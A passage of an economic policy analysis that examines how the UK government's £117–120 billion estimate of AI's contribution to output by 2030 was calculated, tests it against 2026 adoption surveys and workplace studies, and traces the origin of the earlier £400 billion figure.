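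BCG fitted its adoption curve to the spread of the internet in the UK, which provides a check on DSIT's timing. On BCG's curve, about 57% of the ten-year rise in adoption happens in the first six years, compared with 34% on DSIT's medium path. Applying BCG's timing to the OECD's ten-year gain would give around £163 billion in 2030. That figure is probably too high for the OECD's medium scenario, which ends at 47% adoption, because BCG expects far more firms to adopt AI within ten years and a steeper curve passes through its middle stretch sooner.

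All these S-curves point upwards, but the gains from a technology lag behind its adoption, a pattern that economists call a J-curve. Filippucci and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that few firms have moved beyond pilot projects to large productivity gains, but they don't model the delay. DSIT doesn't model it either, and its fourth equation gives each firm its full gain in the year it adopts AI.

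If the gain came one year after adoption, output in 2030 would reflect the adoption rate of 2029, and the medium estimate would fall to £94 billion. A two-year delay would reduce it to £75 billion. Each year of delay cuts the estimate by a fifth because adoption on DSIT's path grows by a quarter each year.

The effects of an S-curve with a high ceiling and a one-year delay roughly cancel out, so the department's simple curve gives a reasonable estimate, though this may be luck. DSIT doesn't mention the J-curve or say why it preferred constant growth to the OECD's curve.

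The path is also sensitive to its starting point, the OECD's estimate of 5% adoption in 2024. If adoption still reaches 47% in 2034, starting from 3% lowers the medium estimate for 2030 to £96 billion, and starting from 8% raises it to £142 billion.

#### The gain that was already there in 2024

Oddly, in the table of yearly values, output is already 1.1% above the baseline in 2024, before any of the projected growth in adoption. The adoption adjustment for that year is 5% ÷ 47%, or 10.6%, and 10.6% of a 10.1% gain is 1.1%. This comes to about £28 billion on that year's GVA of £2,568 billion.

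If 5% of firms were regularly using AI in their core work in 2024, it was presumably adding something to the economy. But the three scenarios give different amounts for that year: £17 billion in the slow case, £28 billion in the medium case and £29 billion in the rapid case. These can't all be right, because 2024 is in the past and all three scenarios use the same 5% adoption rate. The medium and rapid figures are higher because DSIT applies the expanded capabilities from the start, as if firms in 2024 already had all the extra software those scenarios assume. If those capabilities instead arrived evenly over the decade, the medium estimate for 2030 would be about £99 billion.

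The larger issue is whether a statement about what AI "could add" by 2030 should include a gain that already existed in 2024, since most readers will take the phrase to mean new output. BCG also scales its gains by adoption, but it first subtracts the starting adoption rate, so it counts only new adoption and its gain in the first year is zero.

How to make this correction to DSIT's figure depends on what the OECD's 10.1% covers. If it is the total gain from having 47% of firms using AI, the part due to the first 5% has to be subtracted. That part is 1.1% of output, or £31 billion on the larger 2030 baseline, which leaves about £87 billion. If the 10.1% is only the gain from the rise from 5% to 47%, nothing needs to be subtracted, but the adoption adjustment should measure progress through that rise. By 2030, adoption has risen by 14.2 of the 42 percentage points, or 34% of the way, which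 gives about £97 billion.

Filippucci and colleagues, the OECD economists, have since written that their previous papers covered the total gains from the expected level of adoption, whereas their 2026 calculations cover only the gains still to come from rising adoption. The June 2025 study is one of those previous papers. In slides they presented in May 2025, they also multiply by the adoption rate rather than by its change.

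The OECD formula set out earlier is therefore the 2026 version, which ends with the increase in the share of firms using AI. For the growth rates that the government uses, the last term should be the level of adoption in 2034. In the IT services example, this would raise the gain in the slow scenario from 3.8% to 4.5%.

The gap between the OECD's rapid and medium results fits the other reading better. The rapid result is 1.31 times the medium one, which matches the ratio between the two scenarios' rises in adoption, while the ratio between their levels of adoption is only 1.28. This is weak evidence, because an error of one percentage point in the adoption rates would explain the mismatch. The economists' own description of their method deserves more weight.

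On that description, DSIT's second equation is consistent with the source, because the department divided by total adoption and the ten-year gain is the gain from total adoption. The £117 billion is therefore a fair conversion of the OECD's estimate into pounds, as long as it means the output due to all AI use in 2030, including use that began before 2025. The £87 billion figure is a closer estimate of what further adoption would add.

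Even the £87 billion figure may include too much gain from new adopters. Filippucci and colleagues report that adoption reaches 25% in some countries in knowledge-intensive services such as IT, but is typically below 5% in manufacturing and manual work. Early users are concentrated in the sectors where AI helps most, so the first 5% of firms to adopt it should account for a disproportionately large share of the gain. The adoption adjustment applies the same gain to every adopter, and correcting this would shift some of the 2030 total from new users to existing ones.

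The S-curve and the 2024 correction move the estimate in opposite directions. Applying both gives £106 billion in the medium case, with a range of £40 billion to £148 billion. This would be a better figure for new adoption than one using either correction alone, if the aim were to stay closer to the OECD's method than the government does. The medium figure is 12% below the £120 billion that ministers quote, a small gap compared with the width of the range.

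### The baseline and the risk of counting AI twice

The £2,840 billion baseline rests on the OBR's March 2025 growth forecast, which the OBR has since revised. In November 2025 it forecast growth of 1.4% for 2026 and 1.5% for each of the other years from 2025 to 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, a brief for the financial news service MNI. At those rates, output grows by 9.2% between 2024 and 2030 rather than 10.6%, and the baseline is about £2,806 billion.

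Revising the baseline down by 1.2% lowers the estimated AI gain by the same percentage, so the medium estimate falls only from £117 billion to £116 billion. This is a smaller change than ministers made by rounding the estimate to £120 billion.

The baseline may already include some of the AI gain, and this matters more than the baseline's size. DSIT treats the baseline as output without the gain and adds the gain on top. But the OBR was forecasting the actual economy, in which firms were already using AI and would go on adopting it. To the extent that the OBR's forecast allows for this, DSIT counts the same gain twice, once in the baseline and again in the £117 billion.

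Filippucci and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that their estimates shouldn't simply be added to existing growth projections, because those projections usually already assume some continued technological progress. A forecaster who extends past productivity trends is in effect assuming that something will raise productivity as computers and the internet did, and AI may be what does so.

The overlap is certain for 2024. The baseline starts from measured GVA, which includes the output of firms using AI. Any gains those firms made from AI that year are therefore in the £2,568 billion that DSIT carries forward to 2030. This is another reason to subtract the first 5% of adoption when comparing the estimate with a forecast.

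Beyond 2024, the overlap depends on what the OBR assumed about AI, but its productivity forecast limits how large the overlap could be. Moore reports that the OBR expected trend productivity growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030. On DSIT's medium path, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026 and 0.8 points in 2030. If the OBR's forecast included all of that, everything else that raises productivity, from new machinery to better management, would add only 0.2 points in 2030. That seems very low even for the UK, so the forecast probably doesn't include the whole medium gain, though it could easily include part of it.

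Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the output in the OBR's 2030 forecast. Output without AI would then be £2,812 billion instead of £2,840 billion. Adding DSIT's 4.1% gives £2,928 billion. AI's contribution is £116 billion, almost the same as before, but output is only £88 billion higher than the OBR forecast.

Double counting therefore matters little when the £120 billion is used as an estimate of how much output depends on AI, but it is a serious problem for anyone who adds the figure to the official forecast and plans to tax or spend the total.

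### From productivity to output, and from output to income

In calculating the £117 billion, DSIT also implicitly assumes that AI leaves total hours worked unchanged. This is consistent with the OECD's approach. Filippucci and colleagues say they leave out any effect of AI on how much people work and hold the share of the population in employment constant.

The result is quite sensitive to total hours worked. If AI made workers 4.1% more productive but caused total hours to fall by 1%, output in 2030 would be only 3.1% above the baseline, and the £117 billion would become £88 billion. Hours could also rise, if AI created more work than it replaced or helped people with disabilities into jobs, and each extra 1% would add about £30 billion. People who choose to work fewer hours might prefer the free time to more output, but GVA wouldn't include that benefit.

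Higher output is also not the same as higher income. One reason is trade, which Filippucci and colleagues built their 2026 model to capture. As AI makes firms around the world more productive, their prices should fall. British households and businesses gain when imports get cheaper, but British exporters may lose when foreign competitors cut the price of financial, legal and IT services, in which the UK specialises. The economists conclude that a country's export prices could rise or fall relative to its import prices.

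In their medium scenario, AI adds up to 0.95 percentage points a year to income per person in the countries that gain most, including the UK, and up to about 1 point to labour productivity. Trade therefore makes little difference to the gains in these countries. But the income figure assumes that they adopt AI themselves. When the economists modelled a country that didn't adopt AI while all the others did, it still got cheaper imports but lost export revenue, and its real income didn't necessarily improve much. DSIT's baseline doesn't include this loss. DSIT takes the UK's expected output as given and estimates how much AI would add, so its method can't show what the country would forgo if its firms adopted AI more slowly than their competitors abroad.

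## How the assumptions compare with AI use and abilities in 2026

In DSIT's medium scenario, 5% of UK firms used AI regularly in core functions in 2024, and the share rises to 7.8% in 2026 and 19.2% in 2030. The few 2026 surveys that measured how much firms use AI suggest that this path is, if anything, too high. Surveys that year put the share of firms using AI much higher, at between a third and two thirds, but most of them count any use at all.

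### Many users, little use

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) tracks AI use through its Business Insights and Conditions Survey. It counts a firm as a user if the firm reports using at least one technology from a list that ranges from language models to robotics. In June 2026, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were users, up from 12% in September 2023. The rate was 28% among businesses with fewer than ten employees and 49% among those with 250 or more.

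A government phone survey gives a similar figure. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), commissioned by DSIT, covers 3,503 businesses interviewed between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of the businesses surveyed used at least one AI technology, up from 16% in the previous year's survey. The doubling probably exaggerates the trend. In ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025), the share of all businesses using AI rose only from 20% in June 2025 to 23% in September, and the *AI adoption plan digital and technologies* gives 25% for December.

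Business groups and academics have found higher rates. The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), a business lobby group, found that 54% of firms used AI in 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia, and found that 71% of the UK firms used AI. The ONS attributes much of the difference between estimates to who answers the questions. Executives take a broad view of the whole firm, while lower estimates come from asking about particular workers or functions.

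None of these rates is directly comparable with DSIT's 7.8%, because a firm can count as a user if just one employee uses a free chatbot. In June 2026 ONS began asking how extensively firms use AI, and only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees answered "extensively". That is 3.5% of all firms of that size (35% × 10%).

Two surveys of smaller businesses also measured how far firms had built AI into their work. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* surveyed owners and managers of 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees online in May 2026. SMEweb's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of these firms used AI regularly but only 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Etheridge and Morais analysed BCC data on nearly 700 firms and found that around one in ten had AI systems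 tailored to their operations.

| What counts as use | Source | When in 2026 | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI technology, according to senior executives | Yotzov and colleagues, UK firms | Published February | 71% |
| Any active use | BCC, mostly smaller firms | Published March | 54% |
| At least one AI technology | ONS, ten or more employees | June | 35% |
| At least one AI technology | Government phone survey | January–April | 32% |
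| Regular use | Enterprise Nation, under 250 employees | May | 21% |
| A tailored AI system | Etheridge and Morais, smaller firms | Early 2026 | About 10% |
| *Regular use in core functions* | *DSIT's medium path* | *2026* | *7.8%* |
| Embedded in daily work across the business | Enterprise Nation, under 250 employees | May | 6% |
| Extensive use | ONS, ten or more employees | June | 3.5% |

The OECD does not use the word "extensive", and a firm could use AI every day in one core function without calling its use extensive, which would put the true figure above 3.5%. The 21% figure for regular use is too broad, since it includes firms that use AI regularly for tasks outside their core functions. DSIT's 7.8% is therefore plausible, though it is above both of the strictest survey measures.

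#### Why use stays shallow

Most firms have started with the easy jobs. Ingham reports that firms using or planning to use AI in the government survey most often named administration (81%), followed by marketing (71%), and that the typical tool generated text. An estate agent, for example, might use AI to draft property descriptions but handle valuations and viewings as before. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools of high or critical importance to their operations.

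Much of the use is also informal. ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms reported using it, and some of those workers presumably use tools their employer doesn't know about. The average number of AI technologies per adopting firm has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives use AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the OECD's medium scenario, by contrast, adopting firms use AI for every exposed task, which is close to half of the average firm's work.

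Deeper use seems to depend on management and skills, which a firm can't buy with an AI subscription. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, matched firms' use of technology with a survey of their management practices. Good management was more strongly associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies, and firms that set targets well were more likely to have adopted AI. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may just try new things sooner. But if management is the constraint, falling prices won't do much to spread AI to poorly managed firms. Skills are also short. In the government survey, 67% of adopters named limited skills, expertise or understanding of uses as a barrier. Only 21% of UK workers feel confident using AI at work, according to *Free AI training for all*, a government press release from January 2026.

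#### Can firms still reach 19.2% by 2030?

AI use of any kind has grown by about 48% a year since late 2023, nearly twice the 25% a year that DSIT assumes for core use. Whether the estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on whether core use will spread as quickly as AI use of any kind has.

The strictest starting point is 3.5% of firms in mid-2026. If that share grows by 25% a year, it reaches only 8.6% by 2030, and the medium estimate falls from £117 billion to about £53 billion. If it grows by 48% a year, it reaches 16.6%, and the estimate is about £102 billion. If the starting share is instead Enterprise Nation's 6% and grows by 25% a year, it reaches 14.7%, and the estimate is £90 billion. Growth of 48% a year is hard to sustain, but it is much easier from 3.5% than from 35%, because almost every firm could still become an adopter.

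Reaching 19.2% wouldn't require new users if 55% to 60% of the firms that already use AI moved it into their core work. The medium scenario's 47% in 2034 would be harder to reach. In the government survey, users and firms with plans to adopt made up only 38% of businesses, so even if all of them became core users, the rest would have to come from firms that had no plans or thought AI irrelevant to them. However, the share calling AI irrelevant fell quickly, from 51% to 38% in a year.

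Counting firms understates the reach of AI use in general, because large firms are more likely to use AI and produce more, but this doesn't seem to be true of extensive use. Among firms using AI, 17% of the smallest said they used it extensively, compared with 9% of the largest. Multiplied by the adoption rates, that's 4.8% of all the smallest firms and 4.4% of all the largest. These percentages are rough, because respondents at large firms were much more likely to be unsure, and ONS describes the new results as early indications.

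Differences in adoption between sectors are a clearer reason to raise the estimate. In the ONS survey, 58% of information and communication businesses use AI, compared with 13% in construction. This supports the earlier point that AI spreads first where it can help with the most tasks.

### From chatbots to agents

The language models of 2023 mostly answered one prompt at a time. To get a program, a user typed a request, copied the code out of the chat window, ran it, and pasted any error messages back in. The OECD's exposure ratings assume models like these, with at most some extra software around them.

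By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent plans the steps, carries them out with tools such as a code editor, and checks its results as it goes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this change inside one software company. Almost none of the company's proposed code changes carried its label for AI-written code before mid-2025, but about 90% did by April 2026. The steepest rise came after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025.

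Better AI raises two terms of the OECD formula, the share of tasks exposed and the gain per exposed task. The share rises when AI becomes able to halve the time for a task that the raters thought was beyond it. In 2023, a model could suggest how to fix a bug, but a person had to find the bug in a large program, fix it and test the repair. An agent can now do all of this. The gain per task rises when AI saves more time on work that already counted as exposed. If a person spends half an hour instructing an agent and 90 minutes checking its work, an eight-hour task takes two hours of human time, and output per hour is four times as high, whereas the OECD assumes a 30% increase.

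Exposure can't rise much further in the sectors where AI matters most. With expanded capabilities, 80% of the work in a sector like IT services already counts as exposed. If that rose to 100% in the five most exposed sectors, the medium estimate for 2030 would increase only from £117 billion to about £128 billion. Exposure could rise more in the rest of the economy, but much of the work there is physical, such as bricklaying, which software agents can't do. Any large increase in the estimate from better AI would therefore have to come mainly from a larger gain per task.

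Agents could also raise or lower adoption. They take less skill to use, since the person can describe a result instead of working out each step. But a firm has to give an agent access to its files and systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, which is a bigger commitment than buying chatbot subscriptions. So far, large organisations have moved first. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

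More capable models don't necessarily increase output either. He and colleagues found no clear sign that the gain among AI users grew after any of three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026. Their test could have missed an effect because the company's records didn't show which model each developer was using, and staff took up each model some time after its release. But if each new model had made developers much more productive within weeks, the test would probably have found some sign of it.

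### What happens to output in real workplaces

The OECD's 30% figure comes from studies of 2023 tools, mostly short experiments on single tasks. Newer studies follow people at work for longer, and the most detailed ones are about programming.

#### A company that tried to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues review before it is added.

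He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among that developer's coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. The subtraction matters because output at a growing company might have risen anyway.

Pull requests per developer almost doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Under their strictest controls, He and colleagues could link an increase of about 50% to AI. The average pull request also grew, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise.

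The 50% gain is well above the OECD's 30%, but there are several reasons not to put it into the formula. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had keen, technically skilled staff, and He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the developers or their tasks. The gain was largest in newer code and barely present in older code, which could matter a good deal outside young technology companies, since many established firms run on software that is decades old.

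A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, which was only about a quarter of the eventual increase. The rest came over months of further use. This gradual increase is also a problem for DSIT's calculation, which gives each firm the full benefit in the year it adopts AI. As calculated earlier, a delay of one year would lower the medium estimate to £94 billion.

Some of the work also shifted to reviewers, who each had to deal with about twice as many pull requests. People increasingly approved them without comment, while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. If that lets through flaws that only emerge years later, fixing them will offset part of the measured gain. He and colleagues found no rise in fixes after code was merged, but their records end in April 2026, when most of the AI-written code was only a few months old.

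Other research on programmers has produced very different results. He et al. cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who made roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. They also cite a study of experienced open-source developers, who were 19% slower with AI. A public-sector study found no significant change. The tools improved a lot during the period these studies cover, so the older results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

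#### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Pull requests are a step towards a product, and GVA depends on the product. He and colleagues call the number of pull requests only a proxy for productivity.

If AI speeds up coding but not the rest of the work, finished output rises by much less than the amount of code. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new release of a program takes 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If coding becomes twice as fast, the release takes 80 hours, so the team can produce 25% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would limit the increase to 67%.

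If an IT firm adopts AI and 80% of its work is exposed, the OECD's assumed gain of 30% per exposed task raises the firm's total output per unit of labour and capital by 24%. That is about the same as the 25% gain in the example, where AI doubled the speed of coding. A very large increase in coding speed therefore wouldn't by itself show that the OECD's result for software firms is too low. That also depends on how much of the work is coding and whether the other steps got faster.

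Extra releases may also be worth less than the earlier ones. Some of the programs could be small or experimental, or compete for users who already have what they need. If nobody wants them, they add little to GVA, which measures what buyers pay rather than how many products exist.

The rise in pull requests is therefore a reason to assume a larger gain in the task of writing code, but not to increase the assumed gain in finished output by as much. The £120 billion is meant to measure finished output. AI agents are also more advanced in software than in any other field. Applying even the 50% gain in pull requests to every exposed task in the economy would raise the medium estimate to £196 billion, but it would mean assuming that AI helps with nurses' paperwork and shop inventories as much as it helps with programming at a software company unusually keen to use AI.

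#### What firms report

Outside programming, the recent evidence comes mostly from firms' own reports. Ingham writes that half of the adopters in the government survey reported higher overall productivity and described the gain as modest. Costs had fallen for 24% and risen for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate financial effect. Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) describes BCC research in which firms reported that AI saved staff time.

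In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This fits DSIT's path quite well, because 92% of firms on that path aren't yet core users in 2026. But for output to be 1.7% above the baseline this year, as it is on the medium path, the other 8% would have to be about 22% more productive than they would have been without AI. If the gain were instead spread across the 16% of firms that use AI and report higher productivity in the government survey, the average would have to be around 11%. Either gain would be large, so the actual gain in 2026 is probably below the medium path, though firms are poor at measuring their own productivity and may overlook small savings spread over many staff.

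The same executives predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That is much closer to the gain between 2026 and 2029 on DSIT's medium path (1.6 percentage points) than on its slow path (0.7 points). However, the average covers four countries, and the executives have so far seen little effect from AI.

But the executives also expect output to rise by only 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so close to half of the productivity gain would come from producing the same amount with fewer people. DSIT assumes that all of the gain becomes extra output. If output rose by 0.8% for every 1.4% of productivity across the economy, the £117 billion would fall to £67 billion. That lower figure is a reasonable guide only if people who lose their jobs stay out of work. They usually find work at another firm, and the executives' answers wouldn't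 include their output there.

There is little sign of job losses so far. In the ONS survey, 6% of businesses using AI to improve their operations had cut staff because of it, 1% had added staff and 63% reported no change. Etheridge and Morais found that roughly one in five firms with tailored AI systems had reduced staff, compared with 3% of those using only generic tools. This is a small survey, but it suggests that the deeper adoption the government's estimate depends on may affect jobs more than the shallow adoption seen so far.

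### What the national statistics can show

Official productivity figures can't yet be used to check any of this. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, says it is currently hard to fully isolate AI's impact because existing categories don't show AI separately.

Even with perfect categories, AI's effect on productivity would be hard to see. On DSIT's medium path, AI raises output by only about 0.6% between 2024 and 2026, and many other things move productivity by that much over two years. The IMF lists an ageing population, slower migration and a run-down capital stock among the forces that may hold back UK growth, and any of them could hide a gain from AI. A strong year for productivity wouldn't prove the estimate right either, since the cause could be a recovery in investment or the closure of weak firms.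 AI's effect becomes large enough to stand out only towards 2030, when most of the policy documents that use the estimate will already have been written. Until then, repeated surveys of how extensively firms use AI are a better check than productivity figures.

#### An account for AI

ONS plans to develop a thematic account of AI by March 2027. A thematic account gathers figures on one subject from across the national accounts and adds detail. It follows the same principles as the national accounts, so its results can be compared with GDP. The AI account starts with a list of products that the statisticians consider relevant.

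The current international rules for calculating GDP, from 2008, cover software and research and development but don't mention AI. When a British company builds an AI system for its own use, the cost should therefore count as investment, but it isn't shown separately from other software. A 2025 revision of the rules adds AI, data and cloud computing.

Several kinds of AI use will be difficult to value. ONS found that firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality most commonly get AI through free software, which has no price to record. In-house systems have no sale price either. Statisticians also have to decide in which country each part of the value arises when, for example, a firm in Leeds pays an American company's Irish subsidiary for a model trained in Texas.

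Agents are adding to the difficulty. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying software because they could build it themselves. If a company cancels a £50,000 licence and has an agent write a replacement for £5,000, it has the same software for a tenth of the cost, but the vendor loses a sale. Recorded investment also falls if statisticians value the new program at what it cost to make. How much of the saving eventually appears in GVA depends on what the company does with the remaining £45,000 and how well the price statistics capture cheaper software.

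A good account of AI products can show how much AI the UK produces and buys, and perhaps how quickly spending grows. It won't measure the £120 billion, which is mostly extra output from firms that use AI, such as an accountancy practice that handles more clients with the same staff. That output appears in the accounts as accountancy. To attribute it to AI, economists would still have to compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, as He and colleagues did with developers.

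### How far the evidence moves the estimate

The table shows the results of putting the main findings into DSIT's equations, changing one input at a time. The figures are recalculations and, like the earlier ones for timing, aren't forecasts.

| Evidence from 2026 | Direction | Medium estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | | £117 billion |
| Core use is 3.5% of firms in 2026 and grows by 25% a year | Down | £53 billion |
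| Core use is 3.5% in 2026 and grows as fast as any use has | Down | £102 billion |
| Core use is 6% in 2026 and grows by 25% a year | Down | £90 billion |
| The gain arrives a year after adoption | Down | £94 billion |
| All tasks in the five most exposed sectors become exposed | Up | £128 billion |
| The gain per task is 50% throughout the economy | Up | £196 billion |
| Output rises by 0.8% for each 1.4% of productivity | Unclear | £67 billion |

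The last row is marked unclear because it depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs. Agents could also either increase or reduce adoption. The effect of weak demand for extra output is uncertain too, since cheaper software and services may attract new customers in time.

Large surveys of how British businesses use AI now support a lower estimate, while evidence of what AI can do, with the best workplace studies coming from software, supports a higher one. On the weakest reading of adoption, 3.5% of firms use AI and that share grows by 25% a year. The medium estimate would then be right only if AI made each adopting firm about 48% more productive by 2030, instead of 22%. That can't be ruled out given how quickly agents have improved since 2023, but no study of ordinary British firms has yet found a gain of that size.

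## How the earlier £400 billion was calculated and why it is larger

Public First produced the £400 billion figure in July 2023 for *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report on Google's contribution to the British economy. Like the OECD economists, Public First started by asking which work tasks AI could speed up. Most of the report is about existing products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. The AI estimate takes up only a few sentences, and an appendix outlines the method in six short steps.

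### From US job descriptions to British output

Public First took its tasks from O*NET, the US government database that also underlies the OECD's exposure ratings. O*NET lists about 17,000 tasks in roughly 800 occupations. For each task, the firm asked a large language model how likely AI was to at least halve the time needed. For an accountant, a model would probably rate this as likely for writing to clients but not for counting stock in a warehouse.

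Next, the firm weighted each task by its importance, frequency and relevance to the occupation, and worked out what share of each occupation AI could speed up. It combined the results into broad economic categories, using US employment and average pay, and matched the US occupations to British ones. Finally, based on the history of earlier technologies, it assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect.

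These steps give only the share of work that AI could speed up and a rough date for the full effect. To get a figure in pounds for 2030, Public First also needed to estimate how much more people produce when AI helps with a task, how widely businesses will use AI by then, and how large the economy will be. The appendix gives none of these numbers. Narayan told Parliament that the underlying analysis was already public, but only its outline was. Nobody outside Public First can reproduce the £400 billion from what the firm published, unlike DSIT's £117 billion, which anyone can reproduce with a calculator.

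The £400 billion seems to be extra output in the single year 2030, like the government's £120 billion, rather than a total over several years. Public First equated it with growth of 2.6% a year. An economy of £2.4 trillion, roughly the UK's size at the time, would gain £400 billion if it grew at that rate for six years.

The firm's estimate of tax revenue is harder to follow. It calculated that if UK growth hadn't slowed over the previous fifteen years, the economy would be over 16% larger, or about £400 billion at the time, which would provide over £150 billion for public services. But it estimated that a £400 billion gain from AI would raise £200 billion in extra revenue, or half of the gain. The report doesn't explain the difference.

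### How a possible gain became a "skills gap"

Google qualified the estimate in its blog post about the report, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK*, which said AI could create over £400 billion in economic value "under the right conditions". Google's later policy paper, *UK AI Opportunity Agenda*, described the sum as equivalent to 2.6% annualised GDP growth, which tied "value" more closely to GDP.

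The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) repeated the figure without the condition. In it, Matt Clifford wrote that AI adoption could grow the economy "by an additional £400 billion by 2030". A footnote cites the Public First report, although it gives the year as 2024, and the report's title shows that it is about Google. But the main text does not name a source, and most people who repeated the number had probably read only the main text.

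Public First itself changed the wording a few months later. *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025), a post on the firm's website about another report with Google, states that the UK could gain "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth". The firm had written "over £400 billion" in 2023, so the figure changed from a minimum to a maximum. Taken literally, "annual economic growth" would also mean that output rises by a further £400 billion every year.

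On 29 October 2025 the figure appeared in the headline of a press release from Skills England, the government's skills agency. *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* credited the £400 billion only to the action plan. It quoted Google's director of public affairs welcoming the agency's work but didn't mention that Google had commissioned the estimate. The agency's research report does name the Public First report as the origin, in the introduction to *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025).

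The headline also changed what the number measured. Public First had estimated AI's value to the whole economy, and that value depends on software, investment and management as well as skills. A "£400bn AI skills gap" implies that the country would gain the whole amount by training people. DSIT later estimated that training 10 million workers in AI skills would add just over £7.5 billion a year, less than 2% of £400 billion, assuming that each worker would produce 1% more.

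In the trade press, Workplace Journal's *Businesses face £400bn growth loss without urgent AI skills boost* (2025) presented the possible £400 billion gain as a loss. National Technology News' *New government measures address ‘major AI skills gap’* described the figure as one the government had "previously estimated".

By then DSIT's own range, with a top of £140 billion, was public. On 28 January 2026, DSIT published its calculation in the explainer for the AI Skills Boost programme. On the same day, Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, promoted the programme in a Skills England blog post that cited AI's potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, almost three times the top of DSIT's range. Smith used the £400 billion figure again in a 2026 article for a business supplement, *Supporting UK businesses and the workforce with AI adoption*.

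### Where the gap comes from

The £400 billion is about 14% of DSIT's £2,840 billion baseline for output in 2030, while the government's central estimate is about 4%. Public First didn't state which year's prices it used, so the 14% could be a percentage point or so too low. A gain of that size would be very large for 2030. Even in the OECD's rapid scenario, AI raises productivity by only 13.5%, and not until 2034.

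The £400 billion is 3.4 times DSIT's unrounded £117 billion. The table shows how far each input to DSIT's medium calculation would have to change to close the gap by itself. The last column is recalculated from DSIT's and the OECD's inputs, and Public First did not publish it.

| Input | Public First, 2023 | DSIT, medium scenario | Value that would give £400 billion by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in core work in 2030 | Unpublished | 19.2% | About 65% |
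| Share of work exposed to AI | Unpublished | About half | None, because even 100% is too low |
| Gain per exposed task | Unpublished | 30% | About 102% |
| What the figure measures | "Value" | GVA | Unknown |

DSIT's equations multiply the inputs together, so the gap can arise without an extreme assumption about any one of them. If 40% of firms used AI in their core work in 2030, the gain per task was 40%, and exposure was a fifth higher than in the medium scenario, the equations would give about £390 billion.

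#### Speed of adoption

Adoption is the factor that can best be measured from published material, though only roughly. Public First's one published assumption about timing is that the full effect takes 10 to 20 years. If the effect built up in a straight line from 2023, it would be 70% complete in 2030 with a ten-year roll-out and 35% complete with a twenty-year one. The estimate for 2030 would therefore be twice as large with the shorter roll-out. On an S-curve, it would be about 2.6 times as large.

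The firm didn't publish which end of the range it used, but the faster one fits better. If £400 billion were 35% of the full effect, AI would eventually add £1.1 trillion, or 40% of the economy's expected output in 2030. If it were 70%, the full effect would be about £570 billion. That is close to the estimate in Public First's later report for Microsoft, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which puts the gain at over £550 billion by 2035.

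On the straight-line path, extending the roll-out from ten years to fifteen would lower the £400 billion to about £270 billion, and extending it to twenty would lower it to £200 billion. In a similar test in the Microsoft report, five more years of roll-out would reduce the gain in 2035 by over £150 billion, or more than a quarter.

The same report can be used to separate the effect of timing from the other reasons for the gap. If the economy keeps growing at about 1.7% a year, the OECD's medium scenario is worth around £310 billion in 2034. Public First's £550 billion for 2035 is 1.8 times as much, whereas its £400 billion for 2030 is 3.4 times the government's figure. The estimates are therefore much closer for the mid-2030s than for 2030, and the earlier gains in Public First's estimates account for a factor of about 1.9 in the 2030 gap. This is a rough estimate because the two Public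 First figures come from different versions of its model, and parts of the Microsoft report attribute the £550 billion to cloud computing as well as AI.

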